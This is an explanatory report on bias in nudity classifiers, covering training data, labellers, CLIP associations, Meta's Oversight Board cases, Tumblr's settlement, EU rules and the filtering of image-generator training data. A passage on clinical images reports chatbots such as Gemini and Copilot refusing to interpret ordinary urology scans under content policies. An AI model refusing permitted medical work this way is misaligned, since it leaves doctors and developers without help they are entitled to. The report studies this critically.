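Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, and the cards have since become common. François and colleagues say that most of the more than two million models on Hugging Face come with some documentation. According to ROOST, however, no child-safety classifier had a card until OpenAI published one. Seven months before that, in April 2026, François and colleagues had asked developers to report detection and error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region.

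A nudity classifier's model card could report recall and the false positive rate for each group at several thresholds. These figures would show whether the classifier scores all of a group's pictures too low or is bad at separating the group's explicit pictures from its harmless ones. Customers could use them to choose a threshold and estimate how many human reviewers they need.

François and colleagues also suggest that a company that knows its classifier is weak on certain images can send those images to human reviewers. This works when software can easily recognise the images, as with video. It is much harder when the weakness is a racial gap, because the company would again have to infer race from each picture. A customer who learns that recall is 61.3% for images tagged as Black still doesn't know which unflagged images to recheck. The developer is better placed to act because it can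 change the training data and measure the result.

It is uncertain whether publication would push developers to do so. Rodriguez and colleagues point to research in other areas of image recognition, where racial bias fell after companies became more open. But customers in those areas may have had more choice. François and colleagues count fewer than five commercially available classifiers for new abuse material and say that switching between them is costly, so a vendor with poor figures might lose little business. The first vendor to publish also risks criticism that competitors avoid by publishing nothing. Mitchell, François and J. Nathan Matias helped write both articles, and François works at ROOST, so the praise for OpenAI's card comes largely from people who had campaigned for one.

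Developers also choose the test images and the threshold for their own cards. Outsiders can't easily repeat a test on child abuse images, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into how accurate these detection tools are. Pictures of clothed adults don't pose this legal problem, so Google, Microsoft and Amazon could publish false positive rates by skin tone and gender without waiting for a shared benchmark, and outsiders could check them.

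## How training images and labels can produce the gender gap

A nudity classifier can score women higher than men because of the pictures its developer collects, the people who label them, or the pretrained model it builds on. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have not published their tools' training data, so outsiders can't tell which of these matters most in commercial products. For the open classifiers, the choice of pictures seems the most likely main cause, though the evidence is indirect.

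### Sexual examples that mostly show women

A developer who needs thousands of sexual pictures usually takes them from pornography on the web, where women probably outnumber men. In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 10,000 sexual and 10,000 harmless pictures, each showing one person, and women appear in 90% of the sexual pictures and 40% of the harmless ones.

| Person in the picture | Sexual | Harmless | Share that are sexual |
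|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 9,000 | 4,000 | 69% |
| Man | 1,000 | 6,000 | 14% |

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A woman in the photograph multiplies the odds of "sexual" by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, and a man multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. If everything else in a beach photograph leaves the odds at 1 to 1, the classifier should give a woman a score of 69% and a man 14%. For someone in a winter coat, with odds of 1 to 99, the scores are about 2% and 0.2%. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier flags only the woman on the beach. This could be why the size of the gender gap in the 2024 audit depended so much on which photographs the classifiers scored.

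The calculation assumes that the person's sex provides information that the other cues don't. If every sexual picture showed a sex act and no harmless one did, a network could tell the two kinds apart without using the person's sex, and the imbalance would cause little bias. It causes more bias when pictures are hard to classify, such as those of people in swimwear or underwear.

Such pictures can be labeled without anyone looking at them. In *NSFW Data Scraper*, the data scientist Alexander Kim (alex000kim, 2019) published scripts that download pictures in the same five categories that NSFW-CNN uses. Most of the links lead to Reddit forums, and the scripts label each picture according to the list its link came from. Kim warned users that the resulting dataset was "noisy" and put its size at tens of thousands of images, while Synced (2019) reported 220,000.

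Kim described "sexy" as sexually explicit but not pornographic, and gave nude photos, Playboy and bikinis as examples. A bikini picture therefore gets the same label as a nude, and a classifier that calls it "sexy" is following its training labels. Kim's description doesn't mention men's swimwear. An optional script adds neutral pictures from Caltech256, an object-recognition dataset, which would add few of the missing harmless pictures of women.

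Kim trained a classifier on the collection and reported 91% accuracy. The scripts create the test set by moving 2,000 random pictures per category out of the training set, so both sets have the same imbalance. A classifier that used a woman's presence as a shortcut would do well on this test.

The developer Gant Laborde used the scripts to build an open classifier with the same five categories, and noted that by default they supply labelled pictures from hundreds of Reddit forums. His classifier is probably NSFW-CNN, which wrongly flagged women several times as often as men in the 2024 audit. That result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Kim gave no count of women and men, so the real imbalance could be larger or smaller than in the example. A direct test would be to train the same network twice, once on the scraped pictures and once with equal shares of women and men in every category,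 and compare the two versions on the same harmless photographs.

### Who does the labelling

Companies also pay people to label pictures. Margaret Mitchell suspected that straight men had labelled the vendors' pictures. She told The Guardian that such men may associate a picture of a man working out with fitness but see one of a woman working out as racy. The article adds that the labellers may have come from a place with a more conservative culture than the US or Europe. Both suggestions are conjectures, because the article has no data on who the labellers were or how they rated pictures.

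If labellers do share such a tendency, hiring more of them won't remove it. Suppose each labeller has a 60% chance of calling a photograph of a woman exercising racy, and a 20% chance of calling a similar photograph of a man racy. If five labellers judge each picture independently and the majority decides, they will mark 68% of the pictures of women and 6% of the pictures of men as racy. The vote removes individual disagreement but widens the gap between women and men from 40 to 62 percentage points.

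The conjecture also requires other people to rate images differently from straight men, and the closest measurements concern harm rather than raciness. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, a dataset in which 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images along with the prompts that produced them. The team recruited similar numbers of people from each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The category for sexually explicit content contained 300 of the images, and the rest concerned violence or bias.

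On a scale from 0 to 4, women rated the harm to themselves at 1.08 on average and men at 0.85. A randomly chosen woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen man, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap between Black raters, who averaged 1.20, and white raters, who averaged 0.77, was larger.

On this evidence, replacing male labellers with women could make labels stricter. But a woman may rate a sexualised picture as harmful because it demeans women, while a man may find the same picture racy but harmless. To test Mitchell's idea, researchers would have to ask raters about raciness and compare how each group rates women and men in similar pictures. They would also need raters from more countries, since all of DIVE's raters lived in the US or the UK.

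DIVE is more informative about how much the labellers' gender matters. Agreement among all raters was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.25 among women and 0.24 among men, so two women disagreed almost as much as any two raters. In simulations by Rastogi and colleagues, five-person panels of women flagged 9 to 14 more images in each category than panels of men did, which is at most 5% of the explicit images. The team had favoured images that divided trained reviewers, so the difference might be smaller on ordinary pictures. Balancing the panel by gender would probably change few labels, unless women and men disagree much more about raciness than about harm.

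Labels can also hold women and men to different standards in a way that overall rates don't show. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, examined a widely used collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs in which annotators had marked some faces as "Attractive". Faces perceived as female got the label more often overall. Park and He then grouped the pictures by traits that tend to occur together:

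| Group of traits | Perceived as female: labelled "Attractive" | Perceived as male: labelled "Attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| Youth, make-up, jewellery, smiling | 75% | 28% |
| Ageing, facial hair, larger body size, neckties | 6% | 10% |

The women's rate falls much further between the two groups. The comparison is rough because the second group included few women, and they may have had a different mix of the group's traits than the men did. Even so, models that Park and He trained on the labels reproduced related patterns. One predicted the label correctly for 79% of test pictures, though this accuracy isn't evidence that the label is fair. An auditor could apply the same method to a raciness dataset to measure how much a bare midriff or tight clothing raises the odds of a "racy" label for women and for men.

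### Associations learned before anyone labels nudity

Classifiers built on CLIP start from a model that has already learned to match pictures with the text around them on the web. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested nine such models, eight from OpenAI and one open version trained on a LAION collection.

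In one experiment they took 20 pictures of women and 20 of men from Google searches such as "female CEO" and "male CEO", leaving out any that were sexually suggestive. For each picture, w, they compared its similarity to sexual phrases, such as "person to have sex with", with its similarity to job titles:

s(w) = average similarity to sexual phrases − average similarity to job titles

They then calculated an effect size:

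d = (average s for women − average s for men) / standard deviation of s over all the pictures

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect for business was statistically significant in eight of the nine models and reached 1.20. The effect for medicine was significant in seven models and reached 1.11, while the effect for science was significant in only three.

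These effects are large, but they may not carry over to nudity scores, because s is a picture's similarity to the sexual phrases minus its similarity to the job titles. Suppose a female executive's picture has a similarity of 0.18 to the sexual phrases and 0.20 to the job titles, and a male executive's has 0.18 and 0.24. Her s is −0.02 and his is −0.06, so she counts as more associated with sex, even though a classifier that used only the sexual phrases would score both pictures the same. The experiment shows that the models give men higher similarity to the job titles, women higher similarity to the sexual phrases, or both.

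Another experiment used photographs of ten white women, each in a black shirt and in a black bra, with angry, sad and happy expressions. The models associated the pictures with shirts more strongly with words for anger and sadness. The effect for anger was significant in seven models and reached 1.37, but there was no consistent effect for happiness. A captioning program built on CLIP used words for emotion less than half as often when the women wore bras. Wolfe and colleagues interpret this as objectification, in which viewers treat a person as a body and disregard her feelings. But any eye-catching garment might make the models give less weight to the face, and a bright hat would have been a useful control. No matching set of photographs of men existed.

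The team also used image generators to see what the models associate with girls and boys. One of them, VQGAN-CLIP, adjusts a picture until CLIP rates it a good match for the prompt. When the prompt gave only the word "girl" and an age between 12 and 18, Laborde's classifier marked up to 73% of VQGAN-CLIP's images as sexualised, compared with at most 9% for "boy". To check the classifier, two researchers labelled 100 images for each sex at age 18. They did not view the images for younger ages.

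| Images marked as sexualised, age 18 | "Girl" | "Boy" |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 75% | 9% |
| Second researcher | 88% | 12% |
| Classifier | 47% | 3% |

The researchers found more sexualised images than the classifier did, so its bias can't have created the difference between the sexes. But they considered only 12 to 25 of the female images harmless, so this check reveals little about over-flagging. The classifier may have missed a larger share of the sexualised male images than of the female ones, as it would if it scored women higher throughout, but about ten male images are too few to tell.

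*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues) studied 43 CLIP models from three families and found human-like biases in first impressions of faces in all three. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) links such models' biases to their pretraining data. Better pretraining data might help, but biases about faces in general are a poor predictor of how strongly a newer model sexualises women.

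The 2024 audit gives some evidence that pretraining alone doesn't produce the largest gaps. On web photographs, the gender gap was 1.4 percentage points for CLIP-distance, which wasn't trained on nudity, and almost 18 for CLIP-classifier, which was trained on labelled pictures. NSFW-CNN doesn't use CLIP and still flagged women more often. CLIP-distance also depends on its phrases and hand-set thresholds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it suggests that the training pictures and their labels may contribute to the larger gaps.

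The causes can also combine. LAION used CLIP embeddings to search for CLIP-classifier's training pictures. If CLIP already places pictures of women nearer to sexual words, the search will return too many women as sexual examples, and the classifier will learn the same association.

### Wrong answers and disputed norms

A vendor could accept this explanation of the gender gap and still deny that its tool makes mistakes. It could argue that raciness is whatever viewers find suggestive, that many viewers find a woman in a bra more suggestive than a bare-chested man, and that a tool that predicts their reaction is therefore accurate. A platform that bans female nipples and allows male ones also needs software that can tell them apart, even if the rule is objectionable.

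Whether the defence works for a given result depends on how the vendor defines the score. A score that contradicts the definition is an error. If the score fits the definition, or the way most labellers would read it, the tool has accurately reproduced a norm, and critics have to argue against the norm itself.

Google's definition of racy content covers skimpy clothing, whoever wears it. If a tool rates a woman jogging in a sports bra as racy but not a bare-chested man, who is wearing less, it is applying a rule that the definition leaves out: women's chests are sexual and men's aren't. Many customers may want that rule, so calling the score a plain error goes too far, but the vendor can't defend it by citing the definition's neutral wording. Amazon's separate labels for female and male nipples at least let customers see the distinction and object to it. Microsoft's 99% score for a man with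 a bra beside him is harder to defend even as a copy of the norm, since nobody was wearing the bra.

The ratings of the pregnant belly look more like errors. Some people consider a bare belly immodest, but Microsoft labeled it sexually suggestive, which is different. Google could perhaps justify its rating under its clause on sensitive parts of the body, but that would require a very broad reading, and "very likely" is a confident rating for a borderline case. A shortage of harmless pictures of pregnant women in the training data would be enough to produce these ratings.

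Microsoft's tool misclassified the picture of a breast examination, while Amazon's probably applied a written rule correctly. Training on more pictures of medical examinations could correct Microsoft's tool but wouldn't help with Amazon's, because a model that learned the rule perfectly would still flag the picture. Amazon would have to change the rule or add a medical exception.

Abeba Birhane told The Guardian that raciness has no single agreed definition because ideas of it differ between cultures, whereas people can largely agree on whether a picture shows a table. A raciness score can therefore be accurate only for a particular group of viewers, and a vendor that sells one score worldwide has chosen that group without naming it. Some scores are still more defensible than others, because people who disagree about bikinis can agree that a demonstration of a cancer check isn't explicitly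 sexual.

A classifier that copies a social norm can also reinforce it. Mitchell described the harm as the idea that women must cover themselves more than men, which turns into social pressure "as this becomes the norm of what you see". If platforms hide women in sports bras but show bare-chested men, the remaining pictures make sports bras look more unusual than they are. A developer who later collects harmless training examples from those platforms will find fewer women in sports bras.

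Vendors could make the choice of viewers visible by publishing how different groups rated the same pictures. They would need human raters. When Rastogi and colleagues asked a small AI model to rate images as a member of each demographic group would, its scores correlated at only about 0.23 with that group's actual ratings. Vendors could also replace "racy" with labels that people can check, such as "bra" or "bare midriff", and let each customer decide which to restrict. A customer who restricted bras and allowed bare chests would still treat women and men differently, but the decision would be the customer's and easier to challenge.

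## Breast cancer images on Instagram and the reviews that followed

In October 2020, a nudity classifier on Instagram removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer, although Instagram's rules allowed it. Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's tools also gave high scores to a photo of a breast examination, but nobody outside those companies could make them explain why. In the Instagram case, an outside body could question the company and publish its answers. The company then changed how it detects nudity, but it has not published error rates for women and men.

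### The post and its removal

The user posted a single picture made up of eight photographs, with captions such as "ripples", "clusters" and "wounds". The user explained in a Portuguese title that it showed signs of breast cancer, and made it pink for "Pink October", an international awareness campaign. Five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples, and in the other three the nipples were out of shot or covered by a hand. Software detected and removed the post. The user appealed to Facebook (now Meta), and then to the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that the company set up to review its moderation decisions.

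The Oversight Board's January 2021 decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, found that the post broke no rule. Facebook's standards banned uncovered female nipples but made an exception for health-related pictures, and listed breast cancer awareness as an example. Instagram's own guidelines allowed photos of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but didn't mention breast cancer awareness, and the removal notice cited only those guidelines. A user who looked up the rule could easily have concluded that the removal was correct.

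Facebook restored the post in early December 2020, after the Board chose the case, and admitted that it had not known about the mistake until then. It asked the Board to drop the case because Facebook and the user no longer disagreed. The Board refused, partly because Facebook could otherwise avoid review by reversing its decision at the last moment. The campaign month was also over, so restoring the post could not undo the harm.

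Facebook also argued that it made no difference whether software or a person had removed the post, but the Board disagreed. It accepted that a platform of this size needs software to find banned content, but concluded that software removes too much when it handles context poorly and nobody checks the results.

The Board based its finding about discrimination on the wording of Facebook's rule. The rule banned female nipples and allowed male ones, so inaccurate enforcement would "likely have a disproportionate impact on women". This reasoning holds even if a classifier is equally accurate on both sexes, because only images of women's nipples need an exception, which the software could overlook. The Guardian made a different claim, that the vendors' tools score women higher than men in comparable pictures. The Board did not compare scores or error rates for women and men.

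### What text adds to a photograph

Facebook's exception depends on why someone posts a picture. The same photograph of a breast can be allowed in a health campaign and banned elsewhere, so a classifier given only the photograph cannot apply the rule correctly in both cases. The purpose may be stated in a caption, a hashtag, or text inside the picture, which software has to extract first. The Brazilian user wrote no caption, so all the context was in the picture.

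Suppose that 100,000 posts show uncovered female nipples and 200 of them are about breast cancer. If nothing else is known about a post, the chance that it is about breast cancer is 0.2%. Suppose also that the words "breast cancer" appear in 180 of the 200 and in 100 of the other 99,800. If a post contains the words, the chance rises to 180 in 280, or 64%. That's too low to approve the post automatically but high enough to justify showing it to a person before removing it.

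The words become a weaker signal once people exploit them. If people who post pornography add the words to another 2,000 posts, the chance that a post with the words is allowed under the rules falls to 180 in 2,280, or about 8%. A system that approved every post with the words would let all 2,100 banned ones through. Meta says it can't train its systems to ignore everything containing "breast cancer" or "cervix cancer" because it has seen people use those words to evade them.

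Meta also disputes the Board's statement that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. It replied that its system takes text in images into account, and that a failure to recognise the words did not cause the mistake. It blamed a shortage of examples, since posts about breast cancer are rare on Instagram compared with posts that break the nudity rule. In the invented example, a random sample of 10,000 posts would contain only about 20 on breast cancer. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Meta needed better text recognition if the software misread the text, or more examples of permitted posts if it gave the text too little weight.

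### What Meta changed

Meta soon rewrote Instagram's guidelines to list breast cancer awareness among the exceptions. The Board had also made six recommendations on automation, and Meta's responses varied.

| The Board's recommendation | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Improve the detection of text in images | Deployed changes in July 2021; the Board considers this done |
| Tell users which specific rule they broke | Introduced notices, first in English, that name the Community Standard |
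| Tell users when software made the decision | Promised in 2021 to test the effect of telling them |
| Let users appeal to a person when software removes nudity | Declined, saying that people already review most appeals |
| Regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals | Described this as work it already does, but published no evidence |
| Publish the number of automated removals and the share later reversed | Said in 2021 that it needed more time |

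Meta (2021) reported that it had refined its nudity detection to leave up more health-related nudity, and Meta (2022) announced the new notices. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* gives the most specific evidence of improvement. Over 30 days in February and March 2023, the improved text detection helped send human reviewers an additional 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. Meta told the Board that the figure for March 21 to April 18 was 1,000. The daily average fell from about 83 to 34, although the two periods overlap by a week. Meta has not publicly explained the difference.

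Both figures count posts sent to reviewers. They don't show how many of those posts the reviewers left up, or how many permitted posts the software still removed. The 2,500 could therefore be most of the posts the software would previously have removed by mistake, or a small part of them. Neither period includes October, when campaign posts are probably most common.

Meta defended its use of automation by saying it typically launches automated removals only when they are at least as accurate as human reviewers. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how a system handles rare exceptions. A system that removed all 100,000 posts in the example above would be right 99.8% of the time but would wrongly remove every post about breast cancer.

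Meta continued to make mistakes. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers 15 posts from October and November 2024, by users in 11 countries. Six contained illustrations of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four showed nipples with captions about someone's experience of cancer. Many posts had hashtags that made the subject clear. Meta agreed in *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) that it had removed all 15 in error.

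These cases are weaker evidence about classifiers than the Brazilian one, because neither Meta nor the Board said whether software or people had removed the posts. They also can't show how common such mistakes are, since the Board selects its cases from users' appeals. The Board's conclusion about appeals was reasonable, because Meta had treated 15 clearly permitted posts as violations until the Board asked about them, and more human review might have caught some of them earlier.

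An earlier Oversight Board case, *Breast Self-Exam*, concerns an animated video on how to check for breast cancer, which a user in Spain posted in April 2014. Meta removed it nine years later under a rule about "real nude adults". The post had fewer than 500 views, and the Board could not establish why Meta acted on it after so long. The user told the Board that "if they were male breasts, nothing would have happened".

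The Oversight Board warned in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) that wrongful removals may also count against a user's account and lead to posting restrictions. A charity that posts about breast cancer every October therefore runs a greater risk of restrictions than someone who posts about it once.

### Clinical images on AI services

Doctors and software developers now also send medical images to general AI services, which have their own content filters. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often these filters block clinical photographs in dermatology, gynaecology or breast surgery. The nearest one, *An Exploratory Study* (Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues, 2026), used scans. In May 2025, the researchers gave four chatbots 16 urology images, four each from X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. They submitted each image through the public website and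 asked the chatbot to identify the type of scan and describe the findings. They then repeated the test with an arrow pointing to the main finding.

ChatGPT and Grok answered every time. Google's Gemini refused all 16 images, and Microsoft's Copilot refused four (25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 50%). All the refusals were content-policy messages. Yudovich and colleagues asked about each image only once in each form, so they could not tell whether Copilot would have refused the same four again.

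A nudity filter probably didn't cause these refusals. Copilot refused ultrasound images of a kidney stone, a normal bladder and a swollen kidney, and an MRI scan of a kidney tumour, but it answered when shown a hydrocele, which is fluid around a testicle. Gemini refused every image, which looks more like the result of a rule against interpreting medical images. The study shows that content policies can make a service useless for a medical task, but the refusal rates it reports can't be applied to photographs of skin or breasts.

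A start-up that used Gemini to detect skin diseases complained in *Flagging Issues Impacting Our Operations*, a post on Google's developer forum, that the service had begun to block many of its images. The start-up didn't report what share were blocked, and the messages it quoted ("other" and "content not permitted") don't identify the filter responsible. A useful test would be to submit photographs of the same skin condition on the forearm, breast and groin, from both women and men, and compare how often each service refused them.

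### Tumblr's settlement with New York City

The Oversight Board can recommend an audit, but Meta doesn't have to carry one out. New York City's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city's anti-discrimination law, obtained a binding commitment from Tumblr, a blogging site that banned adult content in 2018. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 233* records reports that the software Tumblr used to enforce the ban flagged inoffensive images as explicit. The commission opened an investigation in December 2018. It alleged that the ban had disproportionately affected LGBTQ users.

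The two sides settled in 2022. Engadget's *Tumblr will review its moderation algorithms after a porn ban-related settlement* reports that Tumblr agreed to bring in an expert to check its moderation algorithms for bias, train its moderators, revise its appeals process and reassess about 3,000 old cases. Tumblr also had to track appeals that alleged bias over sexual orientation or gender identity, according to the New York City Commission on Human Rights' *Tumblr Nycchr Settlement*.

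No result of the expert's review is publicly known as of October 2026. Even a published result might not have settled the original allegation, because Tumblr had replaced its first classifier before it signed. A review of the new classifier could show whether current users faced bias, but not whether the old one had caused the complaints.

The expert also had a harder task than an auditor comparing women with men, because photographs seldom show anyone's sexual orientation. One approach would be to compare pictures of same-sex and opposite-sex couples in similar clothes and poses. Another would be to compare error rates on blogs whose owners describe themselves as gay or transgender with error rates on similar blogs. Either would measure only part of what the Commission alleged, since a ban on adult content can affect one group more than others just because its members post more of that content.

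### Notice, reasons and appeal

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that has applied in full since February 2024, requires some of what the Board asked of Meta. A platform that removes a post for breaking its rules must give the user a specific reason, including which rule it applied and whether it used automated tools. Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. They can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision isn't binding. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

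Platforms must also give reasons when they demote a post for breaking their rules, which is one form of shadowbanning. They don't have to give reasons when a post reaches few people because the ranking system predicts little interest in it. A woman whose bikini picture gets 8 views may therefore receive no notice, and she can't tell from the lack of one whether a raciness score contributed. Even a user who gets a notice has no right under these rules to learn the score, the threshold or the name of the company that supplied the classifier.

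Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but they are a poor measure of bias because some groups appeal more often than others. Suppose a platform receives a million harmless photographs of women and a million of men, and wrongly removes 2,000 of the women and 500 of the men. If 20% of the women and 60% of the men appeal, and all of them win, the platform restores 400 photographs of women and 300 of men. The difference looks small if measured by restored photographs, but the false positive rate for women is four times the rate for men.

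The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language, but not by the gender or skin tone of the people pictured. To calculate error rates by gender or skin tone, a platform would have to audit a random sample of everything users upload, including pictures its software never flagged. OpenAI's model card gives recall by racial group for one classifier, but neither the Oversight Board's recommendations nor the EU's rules require Meta to publish anything similar for Instagram.

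## Nudity classifiers as filters on the training data of image generators

Before training an image generator, developers often run a nudity classifier over the pictures they have collected and delete those that score too high. A generator learns to produce the kinds of pictures it was trained on, so one trained on little pornography is worse at producing it. If the classifier over-flags women, the training data also contains fewer harmless pictures of women. Instagram users can notice that a post has been removed and appeal, but people whose pictures are filtered out of a training set get no notice, and most never knew that a developer had collected the pictures.

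### How many pictures of women a filter removes

Developers collect captioned pictures from the web by the hundred million or the billion, too many to check by hand, so they filter them with a classifier. They tend to set its threshold low, because keeping an explicit picture seems much worse than discarding a harmless one. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company could always add more data later, but that making a model forget something is much harder. A low threshold is sensible as long as the harmless pictures it removes are a representative sample of all the harmless ones, which they aren't when the classifier is biased.

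The table gives an idea of the effect by applying the false positive rates that Leu and colleagues measured for LAION's CLIP-classifier to one million harmless pictures of women and one million of men.

| False positive rates used | Women left | Men left | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before filtering) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| GCC: 18.53% and 0.66% | 814,700 | 993,400 | 45.1% |
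| MSCOCO: 5.123% and 0.798% | 948,770 | 992,020 | 48.9% |

Whatever mix a developer starts with, filtering multiplies the ratio of women to men by

(1 − false positive rate for women) / (1 − false positive rate for men)

This factor is 0.82 with the GCC rates and 0.96 with the MSCOCO rates. Web collections often contain more men than women even before filtering. Women made up 36% of the GCC pictures in the audit's gender comparison, and the filter would have reduced their share to 32%.

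A fall of one to five percentage points can hide a much bigger change in what the remaining pictures show. Suppose that 100,000 of the million pictures of women show them in swimwear or gym clothes, and that the filter removes 90% of those, leaving 10,000. To match the GCC rate overall, it must also remove about 95,000 of the other 900,000. If 100,000 of the pictures of men show similar clothing, at least 93,400 of those remain, because the filter removes only 6,600 pictures of men in all. The generator's training data would then contain at least nine pictures of men in such clothes for every one of women.

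Women's share can also fall without over-flagging. If the collection also held 50,000 explicit pictures of women and 10,000 of men, women would make up 51% of it, and a perfect filter would reduce their share to 50%. A drop in the number of women therefore doesn't prove that the classifier is biased.

### OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 2

OpenAI's 2022 account of its image generator DALL·E 2 describes such a drop in unusual detail. The company used its own classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from the training data, which left hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. To build each classifier, staff wrote a description of what to remove and gathered a few hundred examples and counterexamples. They then improved the classifier in rounds. To reduce wrong flags, they set the threshold so low that the classifier caught nearly everything it should, along with many harmless pictures,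 and had people label what it flagged. To reduce misses, they trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data and noted which sexual or violent pictures these versions missed. They searched the unlabelled data for similar pictures and had people label those too.

The finished filters removed about 5% of the dataset. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed images did not break its content policy.

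OpenAI then trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with the same settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit material, as OpenAI had intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more men than women, and the filtered copy produced almost exclusively men.

To measure the effect more broadly, OpenAI counted words in the captions. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. The ratio of "woman" to "man" therefore fell to 0.91 of its previous value, which is between the two factors calculated from the audit. Word counts are an imperfect measure of how many women and men were removed, since many captions don't mention who is in the picture. The counts also combine the effects of the sexual and violence filters. If the violence filter removed mostly men, which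 seems plausible, the sexual filter alone produced a wider gap than these figures show.

A shift of this size can't by itself change chief executives from mostly men to nearly all men. The filters may have removed an unusually large share of the women in business pictures, or GLIDE may exaggerate any majority in its training data. OpenAI gave no counts that would show which explanation is right.

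OpenAI suggested two causes for the loss of women from the filtered data. The dataset may have shown women in more sexualised contexts, even if it contained equal numbers of women and men. The classifiers may also have been biased, because of how OpenAI built them or defined the categories. Only classifier bias would count as over-flagging. Caption counts can't separate the two causes, because a rightly removed picture lowers the count as much as a wrongly removed one. Counting the women and men in the harmless pictures that the filters removed would have helped considerably to tell them apart.

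### Reweighting what is left

OpenAI kept the filters but changed how much each remaining picture counted in training. It explained the method with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two cats remain for every dog. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits each picture. If the developer doubles the loss for every dog, the model trains as though each dog picture appeared twice, which restores the balance.

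In a real dataset nobody can list every group that a filter might have thinned out, so OpenAI automated the choice of weights. It drew pictures in equal numbers from the unfiltered and the filtered datasets and trained a new classifier to guess which dataset each came from. The weight of a picture is

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the new classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

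The formula gives the right answer for the dogs. They make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so a dog picture has a 60% chance of being from the unfiltered data and gets a weight of 1.5. Cats make up 1/2 and 2/3, so a cat picture has about a 43% chance and gets a weight of 0.75, half the weight of a dog picture. With the audit's GCC rates, the weights would be 1.11 for a woman and 0.91 for a man.

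The method works only if the new classifier is fairly crude. If it could reproduce the filter exactly, it would identify every picture the filter rejects as coming from the unfiltered data. All the surviving pictures would then get the same score and the same weight, so the correction would do nothing. OpenAI avoided this by using a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, on the embeddings of a small CLIP model. A linear probe can detect broad categories that the filter has thinned out, such as pictures of women, without reliably predicting whether the filter would reject a particular picture.

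After reweighting, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "man" 1% more frequent. (OpenAI's report swapped the two words, as is clear from the earlier figures.) When OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE model further with the new weights, its results came much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed bias.

That was all OpenAI was aiming for, and the unfiltered model already favoured male executives. Reweighting also can't restore pictures the filter has deleted. In the beach example, a developer could make each of the 10,000 remaining pictures of women count nine times as much, but the generator would still learn about women only from those pictures, which are probably the least revealing ones.

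The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that OpenAI made the filters for its next generator less selective, which enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. It again names sexualised source data and a biased classifier as possible reasons why so many of the removed sexual pictures showed women. A looser filter keeps pictures that reweighting could not restore, but it also lets in more sexual material, so more depends on later safeguards such as ChatGPT's refusal of some requests. OpenAI could rely on these safeguards because people used DALL·E 3 through its own services.

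### Stable Diffusion 2 and a threshold of 0.1

Stability AI had no such control over Stable Diffusion 2, which it released in 2022 for anyone to download. People who run a generator on their own computers can switch off its output filter, but can't easily undo the choice of training data. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said it removed sexual pictures to protect children. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He was presumably worried that a model able to draw both could combine them.

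Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* states that the company trained the model on a subset of LAION-5B from which it had filtered explicit pornography. The company filtered the data with LAION's classifier, which had the widest gender gap in the 2024 audit, and set the threshold at 0.1. Microsoft's catalogue entry for a later version, *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, describes this threshold as "conservative".

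Leu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7. A stricter threshold of 0.1 would also catch every picture that scores above 0.7, so it would have removed at least 18.53% of their GCC photographs of women, and probably many more. It would have removed more photographs of men too. The audit didn't report how many photographs of each gender score between 0.1 and 0.7, so it is unclear whether the gap would have widened.

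Lowering a classifier's threshold can sharply increase the number of pictures it removes. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for comparing ways to filter web data, retrained LAION's classifier on the same pictures with a slightly different network. On 40,000 random pictures from the web, the retrained version flagged 7.2% at a threshold of 0.3, 9.1% at 0.2 and 14.4% at 0.1.

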